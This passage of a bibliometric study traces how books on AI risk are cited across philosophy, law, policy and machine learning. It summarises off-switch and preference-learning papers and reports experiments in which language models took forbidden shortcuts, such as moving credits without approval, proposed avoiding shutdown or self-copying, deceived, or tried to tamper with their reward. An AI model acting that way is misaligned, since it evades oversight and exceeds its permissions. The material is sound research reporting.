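He argues that AI systems should remain tools and property for now, but that the law should stay open to change if a machine ever shows consciousness, empathy and accountability. The idea behind the two books helps explain why a future legal problem could be so hard, but his conclusion about present law does not depend on it.

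Chesterman's argument relies even less on the citations themselves than on the idea. He cites *Superintelligence* with "cf" ("compare") to define "superintelligence". For the distinction between control and alignment, he cites a 2003 paper by Bostrom instead of the book. He names Bostrom in the text as the inventor of the paperclip maximiser, but the footnote cites Russell's *Human Compatible* with "see generally", which lawyers use for background reading. A program that extracts references would record this as a citation of Russell without recording that the sentence is about Bostrom.

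On the four-degree scale, both references are close to passing citations, though the passage around them takes the control problem seriously. One chapter can't show how lawyers in general use the books, and Chesterman wrote this one for a volume on law and superintelligence, where a mention of Bostrom is to be expected. An article on liability for accidents with today's driverless cars would have much less reason to mention him.

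### Policy writers look for instruments and numbers

Brundage reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2015 while at a science policy research centre at Arizona State University. He thought Bostrom had refuted what the book calls the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. He also defended the book against newspaper articles that dismissed the danger because current AI was limited. As Brundage understood it, Bostrom argued that making superintelligent machines safe could take decades of research, so the work should begin long before they exist.

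Brundage was less impressed by the parts about what society should do. Bostrom proposes a principle of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but complained that the book gives little idea of which technologies to choose or how to change their pace. Bostrom also proposes the principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage noted that calls to build values into technology were not new. Bostrom also wants AI projects to cooperate, but does not explain how to get competing companies to do so, for example by investing in each other.

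The review also reports an objection that matters to anyone who sets research budgets. In Bostrom's account,

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Once a system can do its own AI research, the effort could grow quickly and intelligence with it. The researcher Katja Grace looked at funding as a rough measure of effort and found surprisingly little evidence that technologies with more funding progress much faster. The formula allows for this, because the difficulty may rise along with the effort. If both double, the rate stays the same. But then the formula alone can't show that an explosion in intelligence is likely.

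Brundage discusses the book because he was reviewing it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) is a better indication of everyday use in policy research. Koessler and Schuett, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommend that companies trying to build AGI use ten techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. One is the "bow tie" diagram, which shows the causes and consequences of an accident and the measures that might prevent it or limit the damage.

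They cite the books for definitions and background. They cite Ord, along with two articles by Bostrom, for the meaning of "existential risk". One footnote about terms related to AGI cites *Superintelligence*, and another about AI systems that seek power cites both *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*. These are passing citations, because deleting them all would not change any recommendation.

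The idea of catastrophic risk still shaped the research. Koessler and Schuett chose techniques that can deal with harm to society, not just to a business, and with events that are very unlikely but extremely damaging. They left out techniques for making sure people perform routine tasks reliably. Concern about dangerous AI influenced the paper more than a reader could tell from the footnotes alone. Not all of that concern came from Bostrom or Russell, since Koessler and Schuett also cite surveys, warnings by AI scientists and many later papers on risk.

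*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could cause human extinction, written for decision-makers as well as academics, makes more substantial use of Ord's book. It cites *The Precipice* for risk estimates and judgements on several dangers. For instance, it takes from the book a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century, and the view that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. On engineered pandemics, it contrasts Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 with another study's judgement that extinction from a biological weapon is extremely unlikely.

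Most of these citations are not about AI. The part of the review on AI does not cite Ord. It cites Russell for the claim that many AI scientists see alignment as a key challenge, and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers for the level of concern. Ord's estimate for AI appears later, where ÓhÉigeartaigh asks how anyone can estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented event.

He is cautious about the answer. He says it would be reasonable to see some guesswork in Ord's total of one in six, and he cites the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. He also notes that the total is close to the 19 per cent from a 2008 survey of experts on catastrophic risk. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, since Bostrom co-wrote the survey report and members of a small research community may give similar answers because they have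 read the same work.

This counts as full discussion because ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the estimates, compares them with others and says how far to trust them. It also shows why policy writers might prefer Ord to Bostrom or Russell. A government dividing money between pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI needs some way to compare them, and *The Precipice* gives a figure for each. But readers may mistake a best guess for a measurement after several reports have repeated it.

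The sample contains no parliamentary, government or UN documents, so it shows how researchers who advise decision-makers use the books, but not how officials and legislators use them, which may be different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, debates on AI policy are now largely separate from philosophy and are mostly political, legal and technical.

### Critics cite the books too

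Some authors cite the books to warn readers against them. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) criticises *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* as examples of harmful speculation about AI. It also criticises existential risk studies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Grba is an artist and researcher, so the paper is cultural criticism rather than social science in the narrow sense, but it draws on scholars who study technology and society.

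Grba wrongly objects that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. Brundage reports in his review that Bostrom describes several routes, including brain emulation, genetic enhancement and links between brains and machines, and defends AI as the most plausible one. A reader may still find all of them far-fetched.

Grba also sees no reason to think that software with a set goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument does not depend on this, because instrumental convergence would lead a machine to seek control whatever its final goal. Vold and Harris likewise explain that the argument requires no malice, human emotions or consciousness. Müller and Cannon raise a stronger criticism by asking whether a program that pursues intermediate goals in the wider world would also reflect on its final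 goal.

Grba's criticism of Russell is more accurate. Grba finds it plausible that engineers might hand critical tasks to powerful systems without adequate control, but objects that aligning AI with "human interests" treats those interests as if everyone shared them, although people have unequal power and want incompatible things. Vold and Harris, two philosophers who are more sympathetic to Russell, see a similar difficulty, which is one of the hardest problems for his argument. People are confused about their own values, values seem to differ between cultures, and a machine that copied today's values perfectly might prevent moral progress.

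Much of the paper is about the people around the books. Grba describes researchers on existential risk as mostly white men at well-funded Western institutions. Technology entrepreneurs finance them, and Grba thinks talk of extinction helps large AI companies present themselves as the only responsible developers. In support, Grba cites critics who question the field's rigour and moral credibility, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Following Torres, Grba also accuses Bostrom of reviving eugenic ideas in a passage on "dysgenic pressures", which comes from Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risks, not from *Superintelligence*.

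ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Torres for the further objection that concern about human extinction, or about the value of people who may never exist, can draw attention away from catastrophes that already affect living people, especially marginalised and Indigenous communities. This is a criticism of longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, which Ord uses to argue for reducing existential risk. It has less force against Russell, whose proposal would also apply to a system that manipulates people today.

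Defenders have answers to some of these charges. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, respond to the complaint that stories of destruction are speculative by saying that people who dismiss the danger rely on equally speculative "survival stories". This is a fair answer to anyone who is sure that AI will not destroy humanity, but not to someone who says only that the probability is unknown and that harms we are certain of should come first.

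Koessler and Schuett offer a practical reply to the charge of distraction, though they were not answering Grba. They begin with present harms, such as facial recognition that discriminates against women and people of colour, before turning to catastrophe, and say that companies can use their techniques for both. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation which handles pandemics and nuclear weapons well would be better prepared for any threat of extinction. These examples show that the two concerns are compatible in principle. Finding out whether one has taken money and attention from the other would take data on grants, staff and news coverage.

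Grba's attack on Bostrom and Häggström's defence of him would each count as one citation of *Superintelligence*. Critics tend to choose prominent targets, so a critical citation is good evidence that the critic considers a book influential. It is no evidence that the critic accepts the book's argument, and it may not show that the critic paid close attention to it. If a field's citations of *Superintelligence* doubled because more of its members objected to Silicon Valley's politics, the count would be the same as if they had started to worry about losing control of AI.

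Software could also assign the paper to the wrong field. Grba presented it at a conference on "Computation, Communication, Aesthetics & X", and a program that matched the word "Computation" might file it under computer science.

### Which book for which purpose

The table below shows how the works use the four books. It omits Brundage's review, which covers only one book. An empty cell means no use was found.

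| Work | *Superintelligence* | *Human Compatible* | *The Precipice* | *The Alignment Problem* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon | Argument under test | Definition and examples | Terminology | |
| Häggström | Argument to defend | Definition | Risk estimate | Popular account |
| Vold and Harris | Premises and examples | Examples and problems of alignment | Background | |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Argument to summarise | Control problem and human values | Background | |
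| Chesterman | Definition | Background | | |
| Koessler and Schuett | Terminology and background | Background | Definition | |
| ÓhÉigeartaigh | | Alignment as a challenge | Risk estimates | |
| Grba | Object of criticism | Object of criticism | | |

All eight works cite *Human Compatible* and seven cite *Superintelligence*, but none gives Russell's own proposal the attention that the philosophers give to Bostrom's theses. None examines in detail whether a machine that is uncertain about human preferences would really let people switch it off. They mostly cite the book for a definition, a memorable example or a statement of the problem. Citing a leading computer scientist next to a philosopher is also a convenient way to show that concern about AI is not limited to one discipline, which may be one reason the two books appear together so regularly in footnotes.

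Bostrom's book gets the most serious treatment, nearly all of it from philosophers, who look for hidden assumptions, rewrite the premises and test the definitions. The lawyer and the governance researchers mainly use the book to define a term or identify a danger. None of the eight works turns an argument from any of the books into something to build or measure, the third of the four degrees of uptake. This is unsurprising, because these disciplines seldom work that way.

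The paperclip maximiser shows how unreliable it would be to trace even Bostrom's best-known example through citations of the book. Four of the works mention it in connection with him, and each gives a different reference:

- Vold and Harris cite *Superintelligence*;
- Müller and Cannon quote the 2012 paper on orthogonality and convergence;
- the Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2003 paper by Bostrom;
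- Chesterman cites Russell's *Human Compatible*.

Only one of the four works cites *Superintelligence* for the example, so a search limited to such citations would miss the other three. All four cite the book somewhere, so the total for *Superintelligence* would be correct, but it would not show where the authors had looked for the idea.

The sample has the least evidence on Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which is mentioned only once, as a popular account. This does not show that scholars outside machine learning ignore the book, because the works sampled here are mostly about superintelligence and extinction, while the book is just as much about unfair decisions by software already in use. Articles on bail, hiring and credit scoring would be a better place to look for its readers.

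## What machine learning papers cite the books for

Machine learning researchers build and test systems, so they could turn the books' arguments into research problems, which none of the philosophers, lawyers and policy writers discussed above did. Eight of the technical papers and research agendas considered here cite *Superintelligence*, mostly to explain why the research matters. Removing the citations from seven of the eight would not change the method or the results. Two of the works cite *Human Compatible*. No citation of *The Precipice* or *The Alignment Problem* turned up.

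The works date from 2016 to 2025 and are not a random sample. More than half came out before *Human Compatible*, and nearly all are about safety. They can't show what the roughly one thousand safety papers from the 2026 conferences cite.

### From *Superintelligence* to a game about paperclips

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a Berkeley paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and one other colleague, draws on Bostrom's book to propose a mathematical definition of value alignment. It was presented at NeurIPS.

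"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who start a machine they can't interfere with had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. It then gives the examples of King Midas and a vacuum robot from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it does best by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. The paper first cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the next paragraph, for the importance of value alignment to the long-term future of AI and humanity. The same sentence says a solution would also help people design usable AI today.

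The technical work starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what they want. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two flaws in using this method for value alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee could end up wanting coffee itself. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, although a good teacher would slow down, explain, and show where the spare coffee is.

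Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. In the paper's example, the two make paperclips, each worth θ to the human, and staples, each worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. It watches the human make two items, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

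Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

- **She makes what she likes best.** Two staples are worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
- **She makes one of each.** These are worth 1.00. If the robot knows that she does this whenever she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

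She gives up 0.02 to teach the robot something worth 4.1. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. This example proves that expert behaviour is not always the best demonstration. In simulations of a robot on a grid, with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones, and earned more reward afterwards.

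"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" cites *Superintelligence* as motivation. The game it defines grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, on which Russell had published since 1998, and existing mathematics for partners who share a reward but not all their information. The definition, proofs and simulation would be the same without the reference to Bostrom. The paper's paperclips seem to allude to his best-known example, but it doesn't cite him there.

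The rules make the human's reward the robot's own payoff, so the game also leaves out a hard part of Bostrom's control problem, which is how to get a powerful machine to pursue such a goal in the first place. Still, a book can matter a great deal as motivation, and the citation would look the same if *Superintelligence* had led one of the researchers to work on value alignment.

A later ICML paper, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives Bostrom more credit by citing *Superintelligence*, along with the 2016 paper, for the value alignment problem itself. But the mathematical problem the later paper solves, illustrated by a human and a robot preparing a meal, comes from the 2016 paper.

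### An off switch without Bostrom

The next paper by the same four researchers, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), cites none of the books, although its subject is one of Bostrom's main arguments. It analyses when a robot would let a person switch it off. The paper appeared in the main track of IJCAI in 2017, three years after *Superintelligence*.

"The Off-Switch Game" cites a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines in check by turning off the power at strategic moments. For the claim that a robot has a reason to prevent this, it cites Omohundro's 2008 paper and a 2016 magazine article in which Russell points out that a dead robot can't fetch the coffee. It doesn't cite *Superintelligence*, perhaps simply because Bostrom also credits Omohundro, whose paper came first.

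They measure the robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone as

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where *U* is the value of the robot's plan to the human, π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead, and E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting for her decision. The second is the better of acting at once and switching itself off. For the household robot in the first section, with a 70 per cent chance of doing good worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of doing harm worth −10, Δ is 7 − 4 = 3.

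"The Off-Switch Game" proves that Δ, the robot's incentive to let a human switch it off, is positive whenever the human decides rationally and the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad for her. The paper then allows for human mistakes, and gives the example that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a toddler a big red off switch. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose a household robot's plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting without waiting for her is then worth 4 on average. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.3 × *p* × 10 = 7 − 10*p*. When she is wrong more than 30 per cent of the time, this falls below 4 and the robot does better to ignore her.

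A robot that is less certain of its objective has a stronger incentive to wait, but a robot with too little confidence is of little use. "The Off-Switch Game" therefore advises designers to represent the real uncertainty accurately instead of adding more.

*Human Compatible* explained the central idea to general readers in 2019, so in this case the idea went from a paper into a book.

### *Concrete Problems* and the early critics

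In their influential paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) cite *Superintelligence* three times, mainly to move the discussion away from it. They first cite it for concern about the long-term effects of powerful AI, which comes last in a list that includes privacy, fairness and jobs. They next cite it for an extreme scenario, a superintelligent machine with a badly specified objective, but argue that people can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios and that relying on them can lead to imprecise speculation. Near the end, they list the book under "Futurist Community" and contrast that community's concerns with their own focus on experiments.

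They propose five research problems and illustrate them with an office cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- It might close its eyes if it earns a reward for seeing no mess.
- It has to learn which items to throw away, although nobody has time to check every decision.
- It should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits that are safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

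The first two problems involve a badly specified objective, as does the scenario that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets aside. The paper's detailed discussion of them, however, cites technical work, including Stuart Armstrong's writing on "reduced impact" for side effects such as the broken vase. Armstrong worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose research the paper also mentions. Ideas from Bostrom's circle therefore reached the paper partly through technical reports rather than his book.

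Another agenda from the same year cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on almost the same problem. Taylor and colleagues (2016) imagine a machine that has to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. It could rent computers and search for remedies, or it could build vast numbers of robotic laboratories that work quickly but damage the biosphere. They say that if people could write down an objective that means "without doing anything drastic", this could reduce many of the dangers Bostrom describes.

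Of the works considered here, this one comes closest to turning the book's argument into a research problem. But the comparison with *Concrete Problems* shows that researchers could state the problem without Bostrom, since a broken vase and a damaged biosphere are both side effects that the designer forgot to forbid.

Amodei and colleagues cite two critics who complained about speculation. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, published a discussion of *Superintelligence* in 2016. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, published a four-page review of the book, "Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence", in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. Davis's review counts as discussion on the four-degree scale.

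Davis disputed Bostrom's view that giving a machine ethical behaviour is especially hard. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead, so that the machine can't change their minds, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The suggestion is more sensible than it sounds, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous could presumably learn a lot about people from their biographies. But it doesn't answer Bostrom's main worry. A machine might predict the disapproval perfectly and still act against it, unless its designers had already found a way to make it obey.

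Attitudes at the time may have encouraged researchers to keep some distance from Bostrom. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the Google research blog post announcing *Concrete Problems*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative". In *Transcript*, a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, Conn (2016) described watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues.

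This does not show that Amodei and colleagues chose their words to please such peers. They also had a good scientific reason to prefer the cleaning robot, since researchers could start experimenting with simulated vases right away.

### From misaligned goals to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, presented at NeurIPS in 2017, also cites *Superintelligence* once, in the introduction. In it, Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that companies later used to train chatbots. They explain that it is hard to write down a reward for a task such as scrambling an egg, and that a simple substitute may produce behaviour that earns the reward without being what people want. They connect this difficulty with recent concerns about misalignment, citing Bostrom, Russell's magazine article and *Concrete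 Problems*.

Their solution is to learn the reward from people's choices.

1. A program tries out behaviours in a simulated environment.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. A second program learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The first program learns to behave in ways that score highly, and the cycle continues.

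If the second program gives two clips total scores of *A* and *B*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

e<sup>*A*</sup> ÷ (e<sup>*A*</sup> + e<sup>*B*</sup>).

If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, this is 73 per cent. The researchers also assume that people choose at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the figure to 71 per cent. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training with the true reward on simulated robotics tasks. It had more difficulty with Atari games. It also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no ready-made reward.

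None of these steps comes from Bostrom. The formula comes from a 1952 statistical model, and Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach to papers on preference learning from 2012 and 2014. They describe their main contribution as making human feedback work with deep learning on much harder tasks. Bostrom's book helps to explain why this was worth doing, but so does their example of training a robot to scramble an egg.

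Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers trained the model to produce what the contractors preferred. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT was over a hundred times smaller.

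Ouyang and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* twice, both times in the discussion at the end. The first citation is for problems that arise only with superhuman systems, which they admit their work leaves aside. They studied present-day models instead, which let them see what worked and what failed. The second is for the advice that developers will need to take greater care over alignment as models grow. The paper would report the same results without either citation, but the first is more informative than a typical passing mention because it identifies a limit of the method. The paper cites none of the other three books, although all had been out for more than a year.

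The list also gives the publisher of *Superintelligence* as Dunod, a French company, instead of Oxford University Press. Someone probably copied the entry from a database. Software could count it as a citation of the French translation.

### Russell's book and Russell's papers

*Human Compatible* appears in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critical paper about the assumption that an aligned machine should satisfy human preferences. The introduction cites Russell's book for difficulties that supporters of this approach themselves recognise:

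- People want incompatible things.
- Some people want to harm others.
- Preferences change over time.
- Behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want.

For the methods that rely on the assumption, *Beyond Preferences* cites technical articles, including Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning and the Berkeley paper that models value alignment as a game. This fits the expectation that researchers cite books for broad problems and papers for methods. Russell's book matters more to the argument here than *Superintelligence* does in most papers that cite it, because *Beyond Preferences* uses Russell's concessions to introduce its case against his approach. However, the paper is closer to philosophical discussion than to an experiment, and the technical methods it examines do not depend on the book.

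Readers can confuse Russell's similar titles here too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) lists a 2022 text called *Human-compatible artificial intelligence*, which is not the 2019 book.

### Existential risk in technical agendas

In June 2020, the technical researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger noticed a gap. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested four reasons:

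- Existential safety affects many people, now and in the future, so it is a difficult goal for one researcher to pursue.
- Computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do.
- Most relevant work also helps with smaller problems, so researchers explain it with those examples.
- The danger first became popular as science fiction, and sensational news reports put some academics off.

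The third reason fits *Concrete Problems* very well, and the focus on short-term issues at the White House symposia is at least consistent with the fourth. The remark does not mean that technical researchers had ignored Bostrom's subject. One of the agendas that Critch and Krueger compare, from 2014, is titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) also cites *Superintelligence* in its opening paragraph for the risks of AGI, though it is a survey of research and cites the book only in passing.

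Critch and Krueger examined how 29 research directions, including explainability, preference learning and shutdown, might affect human survival. They argue that present-day AI does not threaten humanity with extinction, but that some solutions to its problems might carry over to more powerful systems, while others might not and could give people false confidence. A researcher can therefore work on a relevant problem without mentioning extinction or any of the four books. For the term "superintelligence", Critch and Krueger cite a 1998 text by Bostrom rather than his 2014 book.

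By 2025 at least one technical agenda discussed the subject openly and at length. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns of an irreversible loss of human control and says the risks arguably extend to human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, was an early critic who doubted that AI would advance as quickly as Bostrom feared. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. People could use it for research, or to check the plans of other AI systems and block dangerous ones.

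In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues cite *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and a book by the physicist Max Tegmark for a background comparison between building superhuman machines and creating a new species. The argument that agents with almost any goal may seek power and try to preserve themselves matters much more to the proposal, since it is a reason to build a machine without goals. For that argument, they cite Omohundro and a 2012 paper by Bostrom, and they cite *Superintelligence* only for the comparison.

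The evidence available to technical agendas has also changed. In 2016, *The Off-Switch Game* criticized the debate about switching machines off for relying largely on informal arguments. Bengio and colleagues can cite experiments on deception in language models and a case in which a model tried and failed to tamper with its own reward. As such experiments accumulate, technical researchers may write more about catastrophic risk and still have less need to cite Bostrom or Russell.

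One agenda can't show how far the whole field has moved, and this one is a long research plan without equations. The 2022 InstructGPT paper, which is more typical of work on language models, contains only a few sentences on the dangers of superhuman systems.

### Who wrote the papers

The table shows what the citations support. The last column shows whether the proposed method, experiment or argument would change if someone deleted the reference to the book.

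| Work | Book | Place | Cited for | Would the work change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | *Superintelligence* | Introduction | Long-term importance | No |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | None | | | |
| Amodei and colleagues | *Superintelligence* | Introduction, related work | Long-term concerns and an extreme scenario | No |
| Taylor and colleagues | *Superintelligence* | Statement of a problem | Dangers of drastic plans | Perhaps |
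| Christiano and colleagues | *Superintelligence* | Introduction | Concern about misalignment | No |
| *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* | *Superintelligence* | Opening page | The value alignment problem | No |
| Everitt and colleagues | *Superintelligence* | Introduction | Risks of AGI | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues | *Superintelligence* | Discussion | Superhuman systems and future care | No |
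| *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* | *Human Compatible* | Introduction | Difficulties with preferences | Slightly |
| Bengio and colleagues | Both | Executive summary | Comparison with a new species | No |

The citations appear to come from machine learning at large. *Concrete Problems* came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain developed learning from human preferences, and a team at OpenAI developed InstructGPT. These were some of the field's leading institutions.

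But the same people wrote several of these papers. Paul Christiano co-wrote all three, while Dario Amodei, John Schulman and Jan Leike each co-wrote two. The two Berkeley papers from 2016 have the same four authors. Several citations of *Superintelligence* therefore come from a small group with a strong interest in safety, even though its members worked at the centre of the field. Counting citations by employer would make the readership look broader than it was.

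Some links between this group and the books don't show up in citations. *Concrete Problems* thanks Toby Ord for helpful discussions, four years before he published *The Precipice*. *The Off-Switch Game* cites none of the four books, but it had funding from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, all of which support work on AI safety.

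## Ideas used without a citation, and citations without use

A citation count can be an inaccurate measure of uptake because researchers may use an idea from one of the four books without citing it, or cite a book without using anything in it. Studies of citation in other subjects suggest that both practices are common.

### Ideas that lose their sources

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how an idea can become so familiar that people stop citing its source. He called this *obliteration by incorporation*. Physicists who write about general relativity, for instance, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. Merton considered this the highest form of recognition, but it lowers the source's citation count.

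Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often papers clearly refer to a discovery without citing the work that introduced it. They used a program to search the full text of about a million papers, mostly in physics, for these "hidden citations".

1. The program takes the text around each reference and sorts phrases and cited papers into topics.
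2. A phrase becomes a topic's catchphrase if more than 95 per cent of its uses belong to that topic. "Quantum discord" qualifies with 1,916 of 1,919 uses, but "quantum mechanics" is too general.
3. A paper counts as a source if it accounts for more than 5 per cent of the topic's references, so a topic can have several sources.
4. If a later paper uses the catchphrase and cites none of the sources, the program records a hidden citation.

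Meng and colleagues found 343 such topics in physics. On average, the source papers had 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one, though the team calls its figures for individual papers provisional. The chance that a paper using the catchphrase also cites a source fell by about 20 per cent over 20 years, and was lower for more discussed topics. Smaller collections of papers in computer science and biology showed much the same pattern.

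A paper with a hidden citation may still give the source some credit through *indirect citation*, which means citing another work that cites the source. In three of the four topics Meng and colleagues examined most closely, about 60 per cent of the papers with hidden citations did this. The work cited instead is often a review, an application or a book. For one method in condensed matter physics, the two most common replacements were books.

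Indirect citation can therefore raise a popular book's citation count as well as lower it. For instance, someone might cite *Human Compatible* for the off-switch result instead of the 2016 paper that contains the proof.

Meng and colleagues did not count books or reviews as sources, so their program would need changes before it could find hidden citations of the four books. It would also need suitable catchphrases, and "instrumental convergence" is distinctive enough to try. "Alignment problem" would be a poor choice because researchers wrote about value alignment years before Christian's book, and so would "existential risk", which points to Bostrom's 2002 paper rather than to *The Precipice*.

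The amount of obliteration also depends on what counts as a citation of the source. McCain's *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation* (2012) examines the phrase "evolutionarily stable strategy", which comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Of the articles with the phrase in their database records, the share that cited none of his relevant work peaked at 62 per cent in 2002 and was 53 per cent in 2008. When McCain instead looked at the text around the phrase and accepted a citation of anyone's work next to it, the percentages were lower and showed no clear trend. A search for articles that use "instrumental convergence" but don't cite *Superintelligence* would produce a figure like the first, higher ones.

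A low citation count also doesn't prove obliteration. Merton thought obliteration explained why people neglected his early work on focus groups. In *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, Morgan (2021) found that the citations don't fit that explanation and look more like those of a "sleeping" source that researchers later rediscovered. The claim that machine learning researchers have absorbed Bostrom's ideas therefore needs evidence that they use those ideas.

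### Instrumental convergence in three experiments

Researchers writing about instrumental convergence can cite Omohundro's 2008 paper on "basic AI drives" or Bostrom's 2012 article as easily as *Superintelligence*. They can also cite later technical work, such as Alexander Turner and colleagues' mathematical analysis of power-seeking. The references vary considerably across three experimental papers from 2026.

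Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tests whether a short addition to a prompt makes language models more or less likely to suggest things like avoiding shutdown or copying themselves. "Instrumental convergence" is in the title, but the 43 references include neither Bostrom's article nor any of the four books. For the thesis, Hoscilowicz cites Turner's paper and two others from 2023, one on power-seeking and one on shutdown avoidance. Hoscilowicz credits Omohundro with an argument about drives and treats it as related to the thesis.

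This is an example of the fourth degree of uptake, use without naming the book. It is also obliteration if Bostrom is taken as the only source, because he gets no credit. A program that accepted both Bostrom and Omohundro as sources would find the reference to Omohundro and record no hidden citation.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. In one task, a model could cover a budget shortfall by moving credits from another team without approval. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Blocking the official procedure raised the number of runs with shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210.

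Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues credit the thesis to Bostrom's 2012 article, Omohundro's paper and a recent article in a philosophy journal. They don't cite *Superintelligence*, and they cite *Human Compatible* for a different point, that AI systems would be more dangerous if they resisted shutdown and acquired resources people need. Dung is a philosopher, so philosophers don't always cite Bostrom's book instead of his article.

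In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one model at successive stages of training, using the same 76 scenarios as Hoscilowicz. The share of its answers that showed instrumental convergence rose from 25.0 to 46.1 per cent and then fell to 11.8 per cent. They cite *Superintelligence* for the idea they are testing, together with Bostrom's article, Omohundro and Turner.

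| Paper | Credits the idea to | Books cited |
|---|---|---|
| Hoscilowicz | Turner and two later technical papers; Omohundro for "drives" | None |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Bostrom's 2012 article, Omohundro, a philosophy article | *Human Compatible*, for another point |
| Alparslan and colleagues | Omohundro, Bostrom's 2012 article, *Superintelligence*, Turner | *Superintelligence* |

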